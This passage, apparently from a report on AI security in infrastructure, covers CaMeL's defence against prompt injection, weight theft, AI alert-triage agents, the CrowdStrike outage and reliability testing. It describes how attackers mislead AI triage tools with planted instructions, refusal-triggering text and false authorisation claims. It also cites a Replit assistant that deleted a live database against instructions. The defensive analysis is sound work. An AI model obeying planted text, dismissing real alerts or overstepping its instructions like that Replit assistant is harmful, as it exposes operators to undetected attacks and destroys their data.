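Software engineers deal with hostile input more dependably by keeping it separate from the instructions. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich applied this approach to AI agents in a system called CaMeL. They assumed that a hostile document will fool any model that reads it, so they designed the system to limit what can happen as a result.

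Suppose an engineer at a grid company asks an agent to find a contractor's latest email and send a substation plan to the address in it. CaMeL first gives the request to a model that receives no other input. That model writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the plan. A second model then reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools and cannot add a step to the program. If the email contains an instruction to delete all files, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step for deleting files.

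The attacker could still make the second model extract the wrong address, so ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source. Before sending the plan, the software checks the address's label against a rule. If the rule is that confidential plans may go only to addresses from the company's own directory, the software refuses to send the plan to an address taken from the email, or asks the engineer. No wording in the email can change this rule, because no language model decides whether it applies.

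CaMeL is stricter than a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain services. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make it leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message and the origin of its contents.

The separation makes some tasks impossible. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77%, against 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. An agent that has to fix its plan in advance cannot easily handle a request such as "do whatever the email asks", and control-room work may involve more requests of that kind than AgentDojo does. Someone also has to write the rules. If a rule is too loose, the attack gets through, but if the engineer has to approve every message, they get into the habit of clicking "yes".

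The software that runs the program can also have flaws. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of the remaining Python features make it hard to determine in advance where data can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

CaMeL would be less useful for the grid assistant that gives an operator a dangerous but plausible recommendation, because the assistant itself takes no forbidden action. The corrupted manual only changes the text on the screen, and a person then acts on it. A label showing that the advice came from an unverified document might make the operator more careful.

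Partial versions of the same idea help in larger systems. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents that pass messages to one another. The success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with four defences in place: signing the messages, giving each agent only the tools it needs, cleaning up text as it passes between agents, and watching for unusual traffic. The tool limits completely prevented agents from gaining powers they should not have. The traffic filter caught 84% of the attacks that spread from agent to agent, but an attacker who knew how it worked could probably lower that figure.

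### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards or restrictions. Such a theft would defeat schemes that reserve the most capable models for vetted defenders. It would also make evasion and prompt injection easier, because the thief could practise them on the copy for months without anyone noticing.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Someone who steals the model may be an intruder with a stolen password, an employee, or a person who has tampered with a supplier's software.

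The size of the weights file gives defenders an advantage. A model's answers are mostly short texts, so a data centre can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A limit of one megabyte per second would allow about 200 answers of 5,000 characters every second, but stealing the file would take more than 11 days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound traffic in this way.

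Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an administrator could copy them at that moment. Some processors can prevent this with a method called confidential computing:

1. The chip starts a piece of approved software in a protected area of memory and computes a fingerprint of that software.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip.
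3. A separate server checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the decryption key only if both are right.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, which the machine's administrators cannot read.

If an intruder changes the software so that it copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key. Like CaMeL's rules, this check does not depend on an AI model's judgement.

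Confidential computing depends on the chip. In October 2025, researchers including a team at Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server could read the traffic between its processor and memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. On some current processors, they recovered the keys that the chips use to sign fingerprints. A data centre that uses confidential computing therefore still needs locks and guards. The method also cannot stop someone from asking a model millions of questions and training an imitation on the answers.

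Someone trying to steal a model's weights might also have help from the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security and limits on the models' access to other systems among the measures that block unwanted actions when the company uses its own models.

A water company that rents an AI service can do almost nothing about theft of the model from the vendor. If it uses an open model, anyone can download the weights, so there is nothing to steal. In both cases, it should design its system assuming that the attacker has a copy of the model. Cryptographers have made the same assumption about their own systems since the 19th century.

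### Whether training is closing the gap

Many specialists think prompt injection is permanent and that operators have to design around it, using systems like CaMeL and tight limits on what agents may do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, a view the UK's National Cyber Security Centre shares. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

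The history of image recognition also supports this view. Researchers have studied evasion in that field for more than ten years, yet Nasr and colleagues note that variants of known, simple attacks still regularly break defences published at the leading conferences. Training on more injection attacks may even leave agents easier to hijack, according to research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A collection of thousands of attacks may repeat the same attack many times, so its size can be misleading.

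Others point to how quickly attackers' success rates have fallen. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 tries broke through Claude Opus 4.6 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. These percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In September, Shade broke through Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 14 scenarios in which the model controls a computer through its screen, with or without probes. If the scenarios were the same, as the matching totals suggest, this is a large improvement in seven months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

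On this view, a system can be secure without stopping every attack. Locks and passwords are imperfect too, but they work because breaking them usually takes more effort than it is worth. If each generation of models makes an attack take ten times as much effort, most attackers will eventually choose another method.

However, most of the falling attack success rates were measured with attacks prepared for a different model. Gray Swan's contest attacks are fixed, and Shade trained on earlier versions of Claude. Even enlarging a fixed set of attacks can change the measured rate. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Anthropic's later figure, from a set with 670 more attacks, was 4.8%. Part of that rise may come from requests that the product passed to an older model. The gains are real for an operator whose attackers reuse old methods,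 but they are weak evidence of how well a system would withstand an attacker who studies it.

A fairer test would start with a complete product, including its filters and any older models behind it, and the developer could make no further changes to any of it. Attackers would get a full description of the product, several weeks and a fixed budget. They would train their methods on the product and try them on tasks that neither they nor the developer had seen. The testers would record the cost of the first success in each task and repeat the test under the same rules for every new generation.

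If training is closing the gap, that cost should rise steeply from one generation to the next, even for attackers who start afresh each time. New attackers should still achieve near-complete success for roughly the same money if the weakness is permanent. Repeating the test with CaMeL around the same model would show how much the separation adds. The cost would also need comparing with what a particular attacker can spend. A criminal gang might abandon an attack on a water company at $10,000, but a government preparing to black out a region might not give up at $10 million.

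## Do AI security tools add more risk than they remove?

AI security tools are more exposed to attackers than most AI systems because they examine the files, emails and network traffic that attackers send. They can also cause losses without an attack, by wasting staff time on false alarms or shutting down machines that were working properly. A tool is worth having only if it prevents more losses than it causes, and false alarms alone can make even a very accurate tool useless.

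### False alarms and the base rate

A small office with a few dozen computers might record a million events a day, such as logins and file accesses. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed two attempted intrusions a day in such an office, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 20 of the million records are malicious. Let *b* be the share of records that are malicious (the base rate), *t* the share of malicious records that a detector flags and *f* the share of harmless records that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

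*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the detector flags 99% of malicious records and 0.1% of harmless ones, it raises about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten and got the same ratio, 2 true alarms to 100 false ones.

Catching every attack would not help, because the thousand false alarms would remain. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch every attack and wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms long before the share that were real fell to 2%.

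*CORTEX* (2025) reports that large organisations now get tens of thousands of alerts a day. The estimates it cites for how many of these are false range from 40–45% to nearly 99%.

### AI that investigates alarms

An AI agent can act as a second test by doing some of what an analyst does after an alarm, such as finding out who owns the computer and what else it did that hour. If the agent closes 90% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the real ones, the office's analysts get about 100 false alarms and 19 real ones a day, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 2% to 16%. But the agent needs evidence that the detector did not have, because if both judge the same line in a log, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

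In the tests reported in *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of real threats and 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives 85–90% and 70–80%, respectively, as typical ranges for experienced analysts. In Axelsson's office, an agent with these rates would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 7%, because it would still pass on 266 false alarms.

Small tests can make an agent look better than it is. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly, with no mistakes on the 50 false alarms. But an agent that forwards 6% of false alarms would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 50 of them. At that rate, the office would get 60 false alarms a day, three for every real alert.

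Results from live use are encouraging but incomplete. Microsoft runs an agent that starts from incidents its other tools have ranked as important and looks for parts of the attack that those tools missed. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, report that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts over 120 days and judged 80.1% correct. A typical investigation took 28 minutes and cost about $2 in model fees.

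The 80% is far above the 2% partly because the agent starts with incidents that are already suspicious, so its base rate is much higher. Customers also chose which alerts to grade, and their grades don't cover the attacks the agent missed. In a separate test, Freitas and Gharib, who work for Microsoft, hid one attack phase in each of ten complex incidents. With a newer model, the agent recovered about two thirds of the hidden activity.

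For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security team and built an agent that could look things up but not change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its draft report in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

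Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts knew how common certain activities were and the agent did not. In 15 cases, the agent was unsure about a connection that hides a computer behind an outside service. The analysts closed these alerts as harmless because they knew that students often set up such connections, a fact the agent had no way to look up.

### Attacks that the tool dismisses

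An agent that closes false alarms can also close real alerts, which nobody may ever look at again. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Earlier stages of the defence had detected 39 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 then reviewed the alerts and cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller Gemini model did the same for 17 attacks.

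*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack. Each design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated a search that found nothing as proof that nothing was wrong, although they may have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

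Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in this sample. Forwarding every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts, though choosing those rules would have required knowing which alerts were attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would detect subtler attacks.

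The way developers train an agent can make it too ready to dismiss alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* on average and sending it on earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore pays whenever

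1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*

or *p* < 0.4. A model that follows this reward will close an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack.

Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from types of attack it had never seen. In six training runs, the figure rose to between 43% and 86%. Canale could not confirm that the reward caused the rise, but a company that rewards its agent mainly for saving analysts' time should expect a similar rise.

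Limiting which alerts the model could close helped a great deal. In Canale's full system, alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. Of the 127 attacks that the earlier stages detected, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decision, and the model wrongly closed none of the other 25. False alarms still fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new simulations, the model wrongly closed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision. The system as a whole found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had excluded from tuning, mostly because of weaknesses in the earlier stages rather than the language model.

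### Why attackers target security tools

Axelsson predicted in 1999 that attackers would target detection systems as these became more common. AI makes such tools easier to attack because an attacker can plant text in the logs they read, as with the false username in the login records. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that an attacker who hides instructions in a document has to wait for somebody's AI to open it, whereas a security tool reads the log routinely.

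AI security tools attract attackers partly because they have wide permissions and staff trust them. When a tool marks a file as harmless, staff have little reason to check it again, so an attacker who can get a malicious file marked that way does not need to disguise it further.

Attackers could exploit this before language models were common. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that adding harmless text to known malware could make Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product accept it. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker would soon have found a file that worked.

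Cylance sent customers a fix within three days of learning about the problem. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the fix to make similar attacks harder but saw no easy solution to the underlying weakness. It advised developers to keep traditional detection methods alongside machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains that repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and that some flaws may be impossible to repair.

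### Recent attempts to mislead AI analysts

By 2026, attackers were trying to manipulate AI tools as well as people. In June, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the research group SentinelLabs had found malware linked to North Korea that was designed to mislead AI tools sorting suspicious files. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were meant to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

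Other attackers try to stop the AI from examining a file. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes malware containing text on a forbidden subject, apparently so that a language model would refuse to continue. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports do not name any product that this fooled. It also suggests sending a file to a person whenever the AI refuses to analyse it.

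Automated reviewers of AI add-ons face the same problem. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, analysed 35,878 add-ons for AI agents and reports in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) that some harmful ones hide their instructions from reviewers. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, treats such tricks as a separate category that malware authors are still developing.

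These cases show that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed. *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a project called Friendly Fire, in which researchers got the tools to run the malware they were supposed to guard against. This is worse for the user than a missed detection, because the malware might never have run without the tool.

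Canale's simulated attackers succeeded most often with innocent explanations, such as a claim that somebody had authorised the work. Obvious commands to ignore an alert rarely worked. An attacker who could see each verdict and try again got the smaller Gemini model to close 56% of the alerts it would otherwise have passed on. The figure for Gemini 4 was 17%, and all of those successes came on the first try. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch a false explanation, because analysts write genuine ones in the same words. The agent would have to check the claim against a record the attacker cannot edit, such as the company's list of approved work.

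In Canale's full system, the same kind of attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Seven attacks are too few for much confidence, but each one left traces in several places, and the attacker would have had to explain them all away.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The most disruptive failure of a defensive tool so far occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither an attacker nor AI caused it. The computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included many in hospitals and airlines. Hospitals had to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

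CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, watches for signs of an attack by comparing activity on a computer with a set of patterns, which the company updates frequently. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one set of patterns expected 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the early patterns accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never read it. The July update included a pattern that required the value, so Falcon read past the end of the list, into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike describes these patterns as "separate and distinct" from its AI detection.

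Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that it can monitor the whole system and stop malware early. As a result, this mistake crashed the whole computer, whereas in an ordinary application it would usually have crashed only that application. Falcon also loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but millions of computers had already installed it. If the company had sent it to 1% of those computers first and waited, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and let customers choose when to install such updates, so protection against a new attack arrives later.

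AI tools with the same access could fail in the same way, and when a vendor changes its model, the model's judgement can also change for every customer at once. Customers would notice a crash, but they might not find out for months if a new version of a model began to classify one type of attack as harmless.

### An account of net risk

The benefit of a security tool over a year is

losses prevented − losses from false action − losses from compromise of the tool

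Losses prevented should include only losses from attacks that staff would not have stopped without the tool. False action means anything the tool does, or leads people to do, in response to a harmless event. Compromise includes cases where an attacker takes control of the tool and cases where an attacker only causes it to ignore an attack.

For a single alarm, suppose that acting prevents a loss of *L* if the alarm is real and costs *D* if it is false. With a chance *p* that the alarm is real, acting pays if

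*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

*L* has to be more than 49 times *D* at Axelsson's 2%, but only more than a quarter of *D* at the 80% that Microsoft's customers reported. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

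The calculation for one alarm leaves out the risk that attackers compromise the tool itself, which matters most when the tool can act without staff. Imagine a utility where a serious intrusion costs $5 million. A read-only tool, which can only report to staff, prevents two intrusions every ten years. It also makes 2,000 false reports a year, each costing $50 in staff time. A tool that disconnects machines by itself is faster and prevents three intrusions every ten years, but it also disconnects 50 healthy machines a year. Each of those mistakes costs $2,000 in the office or $40,000 in the plant. Attackers have a 5% chance each year of compromising whichever tool the utility uses. A compromise would cost $1 million if the tool is read-only, $4 million if it can disconnect office computers and $20 million if it can stop the plant.

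| Per year | Read-only | Acts alone in the office | Acts alone in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Losses from false action | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $2.0 million |
| Losses from compromise | $0.05 million | $0.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Net benefit | $0.85 million | $1.2 million | −$1.5 million |

With these made-up but plausible figures, the utility should let the tool act alone in the office and keep it read-only in the plant. Even if the tool were accurate enough never to disconnect a healthy machine, its net benefit in the plant would be $0.5 million, less than the read-only tool's. The utility would also have to make a compromise of the tool less likely or less costly, for example by letting it disconnect only machines that the plant can run without.

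The 5% is the least certain figure in the example, and it should probably be higher for the tools with wider permissions, since they are more attractive targets. One of GAO's policy options would restrict the use of autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until someone has certified it.

"Read-only" also needs a strict definition. Banstola and colleagues write that a failed run of their agent only wastes an investigation, because the agent can't change any system. That is true as long as an analyst makes the decision. A tool that can close alerts may not change any of the machines it monitors, but in Canale's simulation that power was enough to hide a third of the detected attacks. A read-only tool can also leak what it reads, which is why Banstola and colleagues ran theirs on a computer at the security team's own site.

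### Evidence that the balance is positive

AI security tools that investigate and leave the decision to people probably already do more good than harm, mainly because so much work goes undone without them. Freitas and Gharib, citing Microsoft's internal measurements, write that an organisation can face up to 232 incidents a day and that 51% are never resolved.

Under those conditions, even a tool that misses many attacks can help. Suppose analysts have time for half of all alerts, chosen at random, and recognise 90% of the attacks among them. They catch 45% of all attacks. Now suppose an AI tool reviews every alert and closes enough false ones that the analysts have time for all the rest. If it also wrongly closes 40% of the attacks, the analysts see the other 60% and catch 54% of the total. Real analysts start with the alerts that look worst, so they would catch more than 45% without the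 tool, and its advantage might disappear. But a team that can already read every alert would catch fewer attacks with this tool.

The Microsoft agent avoids this problem because it adds alerts and closes none. The company's experts reviewed 1,764 of the added alerts and found that 84% revealed a stage of an attack that the original alerts had missed. Only 1.5% were redundant or of little value.

Other studies also found improvements but can't show that AI caused them. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that organisations using Microsoft's AI took 30% less time to resolve incidents. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) found improvements on four further measures, including how often staff had to reopen an incident. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences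 could explain the results. For example, an organisation that adopts AI early may also have more staff or better managers.

### Data that would settle the question

Operators already hold much of the information needed to estimate whether AI security tools reduce risk overall, but few publish it. To measure the harm from mistaken automated actions, they would have to record every action a tool took on its own, whether someone reversed it, and what the interruption cost. To measure the losses prevented, they could randomly assign alerts to be handled with or without the tool, then compare how long analysts took and how many attacks they caught. Random assignment would keep differences between early adopters and other organisations from distorting the results.

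Missed attacks are harder to count, again because real attacks are rare. Suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts a week and five of them were real attacks. An analyst who re-examines 500 at random each week would find one missed attack a month on average, too few to show whether a new version of the tool is better or worse. Planting test attacks is quicker. If the tool dismisses 10 of 100 planted attacks, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 5% and 18%. Outsiders should write the tests, since Canale's results were far worse for attacks that were not used to tune the system.

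Some of those outsiders should also try to mislead the tool, knowing how it works and making several attempts, because the chance of compromise is the figure operators know least about. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, likewise calls for benchmarks that represent real operations and for controls against adversaries. Operators would need to report every real attempt they discover, including failed ones. If a hundred utilities using the same tool recorded 400 attempts in a year, two of them successful, a buyer could replace the invented 5% with a 2% annual risk per utility and see whether it rises as more attackers learn about the tool.

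## Can an AI system's reliability be shown before infrastructure depends on it?

An operator that plans to use an AI system to forecast load or control pumps wants to know beforehand how often the system will fail, even if nobody attacks it. The operator can test the system and count the failures, but showing that failures are as rare as infrastructure requires takes a very long test. A long test is also weaker evidence of reliability for an AI system than for ordinary software.

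### How long a failure-free test has to be

If a system fails in each trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in the earlier example of hourly demand forecasts. After a clean run, the tester wants to know how large *p* could still be. By the usual convention, known as 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small,

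*p* ≈ 3/*n*

So 300 trials without a failure show a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 show one below about 0.1%.

Showing that a forecasting model makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 hourly forecasts takes 30,000 forecasts without such an error, or 3.4 years of hourly use. If one error occurs, the test needs about 47,000 forecasts, or 5.4 years. Aircraft designers have a far stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take about 340,000 years to show in this way.

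Even when many copies of a system are tested at once, showing that it is reliable can take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli consider a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would come after 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, and after 114 years with 10,000 copies.

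The exception is a system that makes decisions rarely and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that the 1.1 million years shrink to 1.3 if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Load forecasting is somewhat similar. A computer that needs a second per forecast can work through 30,000 hours of old weather data in less than nine hours, and the operator already knows the actual demand for those hours. The test requires 3.4 years of good records that were not used to develop the model.

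Nobody has a record of the right answers for a control-room assistant that gives advice in words. An engineer who spent five minutes judging each piece of advice would need 2,500 hours to judge 30,000 pieces, and would make some mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that fast computers now let engineers simulate enormous amounts of testing, so the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results are trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator cannot reproduce some dangerous fault, even a billion clean runs can't rule out that fault.

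### Evidence other than testing

Engineers trust a new bridge before any traffic has crossed it, so perhaps they could trust software without years of failure-free running. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined possible ways to do this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

They began with how little a clean record alone promises. Suppose an observer knows nothing else about a system and has seen it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

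*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If one year without failure is the only evidence, the system has a 50% chance of running another year without failure and a 9% chance of running ten more. Expecting better odds requires some other evidence.

One possible reason is the developer's record. If a company's methods have produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance that the next one is also reliable enough at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is encouraging, but an 8% chance of falling short is high for a nuclear plant. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

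A mathematical proof can be much stronger, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out, such as a valve that sometimes sticks. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problems. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries are progress, though they cover narrow properties such as memory safety.

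Engineers can also make small changes to a design that has already served for years, which works well for machines whose parts interact in simple ways. In software, a repair may introduce a new fault, so the only way to regain the same confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time again. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

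Combining all this evidence supported a somewhat stronger claim than testing alone, but nothing close to one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended designing plants so that safety never depends on such a claim. British nuclear industry guidelines at the time did this by capping the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed. Separate protective equipment had to provide the rest of the required reliability.

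In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a limit on what anyone can show about software, though later writers often quoted 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 as that limit. The reliability an engineer can claim, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and the evidence about it. A protection system of a few lines of code allows stronger claims than a nationwide air traffic control network. Littlewood and Strigini were more troubled that requirements kept rising anyway. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than that for a reactor 20 years earlier.

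### Why AI is harder to test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the system will work. Those conditions can change while a model trained on past data stays the same. Suppose a forecasting model makes a dangerous error in one of every 100,000 familiar hours but in one of every 50 unfamiliar ones, such as during a record heatwave. If one hour in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the model makes about three dangerous errors per 100,000 hours, or about one every 3.8 years. It has a 41% chance of completing a 30,000-hour test without a dangerous error.

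If hotter summers and thousands of new rooftop solar panels made 2% of hours unfamiliar, the same model would make 41 dangerous errors per 100,000 hours, or between three and four a year. The earlier test was accurate when the operator ran it, but its result would no longer apply to the changed climate and grid.

The model may also change. A vendor that replaces its model every three months gives each version 2,190 hours of service. If a version runs that long without failing, the operator can conclude only that it fails less than once every 730 hours, and by then the vendor has replaced it. The old version's results, like a developer's record, give some reason to trust the new one, but the vendor may have changed exactly the behaviour the operator relied on.

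Many trials also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. A test of 30,000 hourly forecasts covers 1,250 days. If the weather usually stays much the same for a week, the test contains only about 180 different situations. The 3/*n* rule then shows only that the model fails in fewer than one such situation in 60. Running the model at 100 utilities for the same week adds little evidence if they all have the same weather.

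### Twenty steps in a row

An AI agent has to get a whole sequence of steps right. Suppose it must look up a pump's history, read the manual, check which valves are open and so on, and that each step succeeds 96% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 steps of a task succeed is

0.96^20 ≈ 0.44

An agent that seems nearly perfect in a one-step demonstration therefore fails more than half of its 20-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would have to succeed at each step 99.95% of the time.

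The steps of a real task are seldom independent. If the agent's failures all fell on the same 4% of tasks, perhaps those with a badly scanned manual, it would complete the other 96%. If its failures never coincided, each of the 20 steps would fail on a different 4% of tasks, and the agent would complete only 20%. An agent can also notice a mistake and correct it, or carry it into later steps. Testers can't tell these possibilities apart from the success rate for single steps, so they have to measure whole tasks.

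### Measuring the reliability of agents

Most tests of AI agents report the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of reliability, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and proposes 12 ways to measure them.

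Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds on a task a fraction *p* of the time, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

This score equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Take two agents that both complete 80% of their attempts at ten maintenance tasks. The first always completes eight of the tasks and never completes the other two, so it scores 1. The second completes each task 80% of the time and scores 0.36. A plant could use the first agent for the eight tasks and give the other two to a person, but it would have to check everything the second agent did. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether the agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs vary.

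Robustness here is the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its normal success rate. Such conditions include tools that time out, reordered data fields, and reworded instructions. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when a database returns its columns in a new order scores 0.75.

Predictability is whether users can tell from an agent's stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The main score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always claims to be certain scores 0.90. If it instead stated 95% confidence in its successes and 30% in its failures, it would score 0.99. It would also be far more useful than the difference in score suggests, because staff could check only the work in which it had little confidence.

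The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall score because an agent that did something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks would still have a near-perfect safety score of 0.99. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

A paper that first appeared in February 2026 tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. The leading companies' models had similar results, and consistency and predictability needed the most work. Models released since then may do better. The tests covered only natural variation and accidental faults, not attacks.

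### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether newer models get easy questions right every time. They wrote 136 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three variations on each, for example with other names or a different layout, for a total of 544 questions. Each model tried every question six times without tools. From the results, the researchers calculated how often a model would be right all 16 times if it tried an original question and its three variations four times each.

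| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
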